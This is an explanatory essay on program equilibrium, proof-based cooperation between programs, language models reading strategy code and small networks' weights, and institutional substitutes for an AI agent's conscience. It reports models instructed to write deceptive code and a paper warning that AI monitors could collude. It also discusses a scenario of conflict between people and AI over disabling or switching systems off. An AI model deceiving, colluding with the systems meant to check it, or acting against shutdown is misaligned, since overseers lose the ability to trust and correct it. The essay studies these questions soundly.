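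In the prisoner's dilemma from Frank's population model, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If the first player submits the copy-checking program, the outcome depends on the second player's program as follows:

| Second player's program | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 4 | 4 |
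| Always defect | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| The same check, worded differently | 2 | 2 |

The second player gets 4 by submitting a copy and at most 2 by submitting any other program. The same is true of the first player, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Both players cooperate even though they meet only once, feel nothing and have no reputation to lose.

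Mimics are a serious problem for Frank's theory because a cheat can copy an honest person's expression and still cheat. They are harmless to a copy-checker, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because any program that copies its whole text will also behave as it does. This holds only if the displayed text is the program that actually runs.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure if the others did their worst to him. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In the game above, the two programs could have the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate only half the time. The first player then averages 2 and the second 5. The first player can't do better by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then defect and hold him to at most 2.

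### Programs that look for proof

The last row of the table shows how brittle the copy-checker is. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other even though their programs differ only in wording. They designed a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

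Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a proof system can prove that a claim would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the claim. Take the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, which would make the claim true. By the theorem, the proof does exist, so both find it and cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so they can be in different programming languages.

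FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which earns it 4 when it could have earned 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but exploits unconditional cooperators. An agent known to cooperate unconditionally therefore does badly among programs like PrudentBot.

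Real programs have limited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots still cooperate under such a limit if it is large enough. If it is too small, neither finds a proof and both defect.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that can cooperate without proving anything about its opponent. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further, after about 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

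### Language models that read and write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. They showed 12 models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code.

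In the trust game, having a conscience leaves a player better off if trustors judge character correctly more than about 64 per cent of the time, and o4-mini scored well above that. But the models had to answer an easier question than a trustor does, because a strategy that cooperates with someone who never defects may still take advantage of someone else.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

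Only the copies told to deceive often wrote code to mislead a reader, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. Although they could read the opponent's whole program, they came to rely mainly on its record.

### Why a trained model is harder to read

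The models in that experiment wrote short programs that played for them. When a model plays directly, its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and from the text it has received, so no line of code determines when it keeps a promise. Nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that a large model will keep its word.

Checking for an exact copy is still possible, because comparing two files doesn't require understanding them. The comparison would have to include the operators' instructions, since two copies of a model can behave differently if those instructions differ. Identical copies also have no reason to cooperate unless their decisions depend on whether they match. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups made up only of GPT-5.2 models ordered the expensive dish in every round.

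It is becoming possible to work out what a very small network does from its weights. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a DeepSeek model the weights of networks that play repeated games. Each network had 1,218 weights, and the model worked out the full strategy in 62 of 66 attempts. When Crayton altered one of a network's outputs, though, the model repaired the fault in only 4 of 18 attempts. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 identified which game a small network played in all 12 cases they were given.

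Reading weights soon gets harder as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Yang in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. Gemma 2 27B, one of the models in the emotion studies, has about 22 million times as many weights as Crayton's networks. Prior assumptions can also lead a model to misread weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 mistook a network trained on pictures of fast food for one trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of animal and vehicle photographs.

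The same work describes a result by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of that model's weights. A model may therefore behave quite differently from one that kept its promises, even if their weights are almost identical.

Agents might not need to read each other completely. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), players choose sets of numbers instead of programs, and each player's numbers can influence both players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 4. A selfish player therefore gains by becoming more cooperative if this raises the other's cooperation by more than half as much as their own.

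*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have only partial information about each other, such as answers to test questions or the knowledge that they belong to the same family of models. In its simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more transparency made more cooperation possible. The paper treats this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the transparency to collude.

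### Proof of which model is running

A trustor who can't read a model can still test it. If the model keeps its word in all of 1,000 trials, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would break its word less than 0.3 per cent of the time in similar situations. But the result is useful only if the model she deals with is the one she tested, and Hammond and colleagues note that a company might claim to run one agent while using another.

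One proposal is to use cryptographic methods that could prove which model produced an answer. If the proof also covered the model's instructions, the trustor could detect a change before relying on the promise. The proof wouldn't show how the model would behave with more at stake than in the tests, or stop the company from replacing the model later. The trustor would still have to trust the cryptography and whoever ran the tests, but would no longer have to take the company's word for what it was running.

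### Substitutes for a conscience

A person carries his sense of guilt with him everywhere. With software, people may have to rely on arrangements outside the agent, and each arrangement requires them to trust something else instead.

| Arrangement | Failure it mends | Whom the trustor must trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The agent or its owner gains by breaking the promise | Whoever holds the deposit and decides when to release it |
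| Liability of the owner | The owner changes or replaces the agent to escape a promise | The courts, and the owner's ability to pay |
| Identity records | A cheat returns under a new name | The registry, and whoever links each name to a running system |
| Legal capacity to contract | The agent has nothing to lose, and can't enforce promises that others make to it | The courts, and the state that grants the rights |

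Escrow works like the hostage in Raub's model, except that a third party holds it. Any deposit above 4 outweighs the gain from betrayal, and it stays in escrow even if the agent's owner retrains the model. Han's simulations support the idea. In them, players who propose an agreement can deter others from accepting it in bad faith by setting high enough compensation. When arranging the agreement costs little relative to the benefit of cooperation, such agreements produce more cooperation than punishment without a prior agreement.

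Someone still has to establish whether the agent kept its promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses smart contracts, which are programs that pay out automatically when certain events occur, and tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of self-driving cars. These work better for promises about events such as deliveries or collisions than for a promise to give honest advice.

Liability makes the owner legally responsible for the agent's promises, whichever version of the model is running. If a betrayed trustor wins her case half the time, damages above 8 outweigh, on average, the 4 gained by betraying her. But an owner could run the agent through a company with no assets, which, like Schelling's contractor, could not pay. Salib and Goldstein also argue that rules designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

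Hammond and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier, so that it can build a reputation as sellers do in online marketplaces. This would make it harder for an agent to escape its record by taking a new name. To deal with editing too, the record would have to show when the agent's model or instructions changed, and anyone deciding whether to trust the agent would have to give less weight to what it did before the change. Keeping such records means monitoring what agents do, which threatens the privacy of the people they work for.

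Salib and Goldstein want to go further and let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Corporations already have these rights. An AI system that owned property would have something to lose by breaking a contract.

Their main concern is a conflict between people and future AI systems as capable as people. Each side would do best to disable the other first, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the side that was attacked might not survive to sue. People also can't credibly promise never to switch the systems off, since they may want to break that promise as the systems grow more powerful. But contracts could support many smaller exchanges, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. If each exchange benefits both sides and more are likely to follow, attacking means giving up the gains from later exchanges.

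The proposal doesn't solve the problem of editing, because someone who could retrain an AI system might make it indifferent to its property or willing to sign it away. The law would also have to specify whether a copy owes the original's debts. If a copy doesn't, a system could escape its debts by moving its work to one, unless the original's property remained available to pay them.

### Threats that nobody can call off

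Whatever makes an agent's promises credible can do the same for its threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays, would work better as extortion if the attacker could guarantee to unlock them once paid. They also describe Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Like anger, it was meant to make retaliation credible even when retaliating could no longer help, but unlike an angry person, a machine of this kind may be impossible to stop.

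An automated system may act on a mistake. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

In the theft game, an owner could install a machine that always retaliates, which would deter any thief who knew about it. Suppose the machine mistakes one innocent visitor in a hundred for a thief. Over 1,000 visits, it would attack ten innocent people, costing the owner 40 and the visitors 100. The owner would still come out ahead if the machine prevented at least seven thefts, because each would have cost him 6.

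Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people in control of high-stakes decisions, but they recognise that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. If the owner can cancel the retaliation, a thief will expect him to cancel it once the theft is over, because retaliating would leave him another 4 worse off. An override that worked only for false alarms would avoid this problem, but someone has to decide which alarms were false, and an owner who wants to avoid that loss has a reason to call every alarm false.
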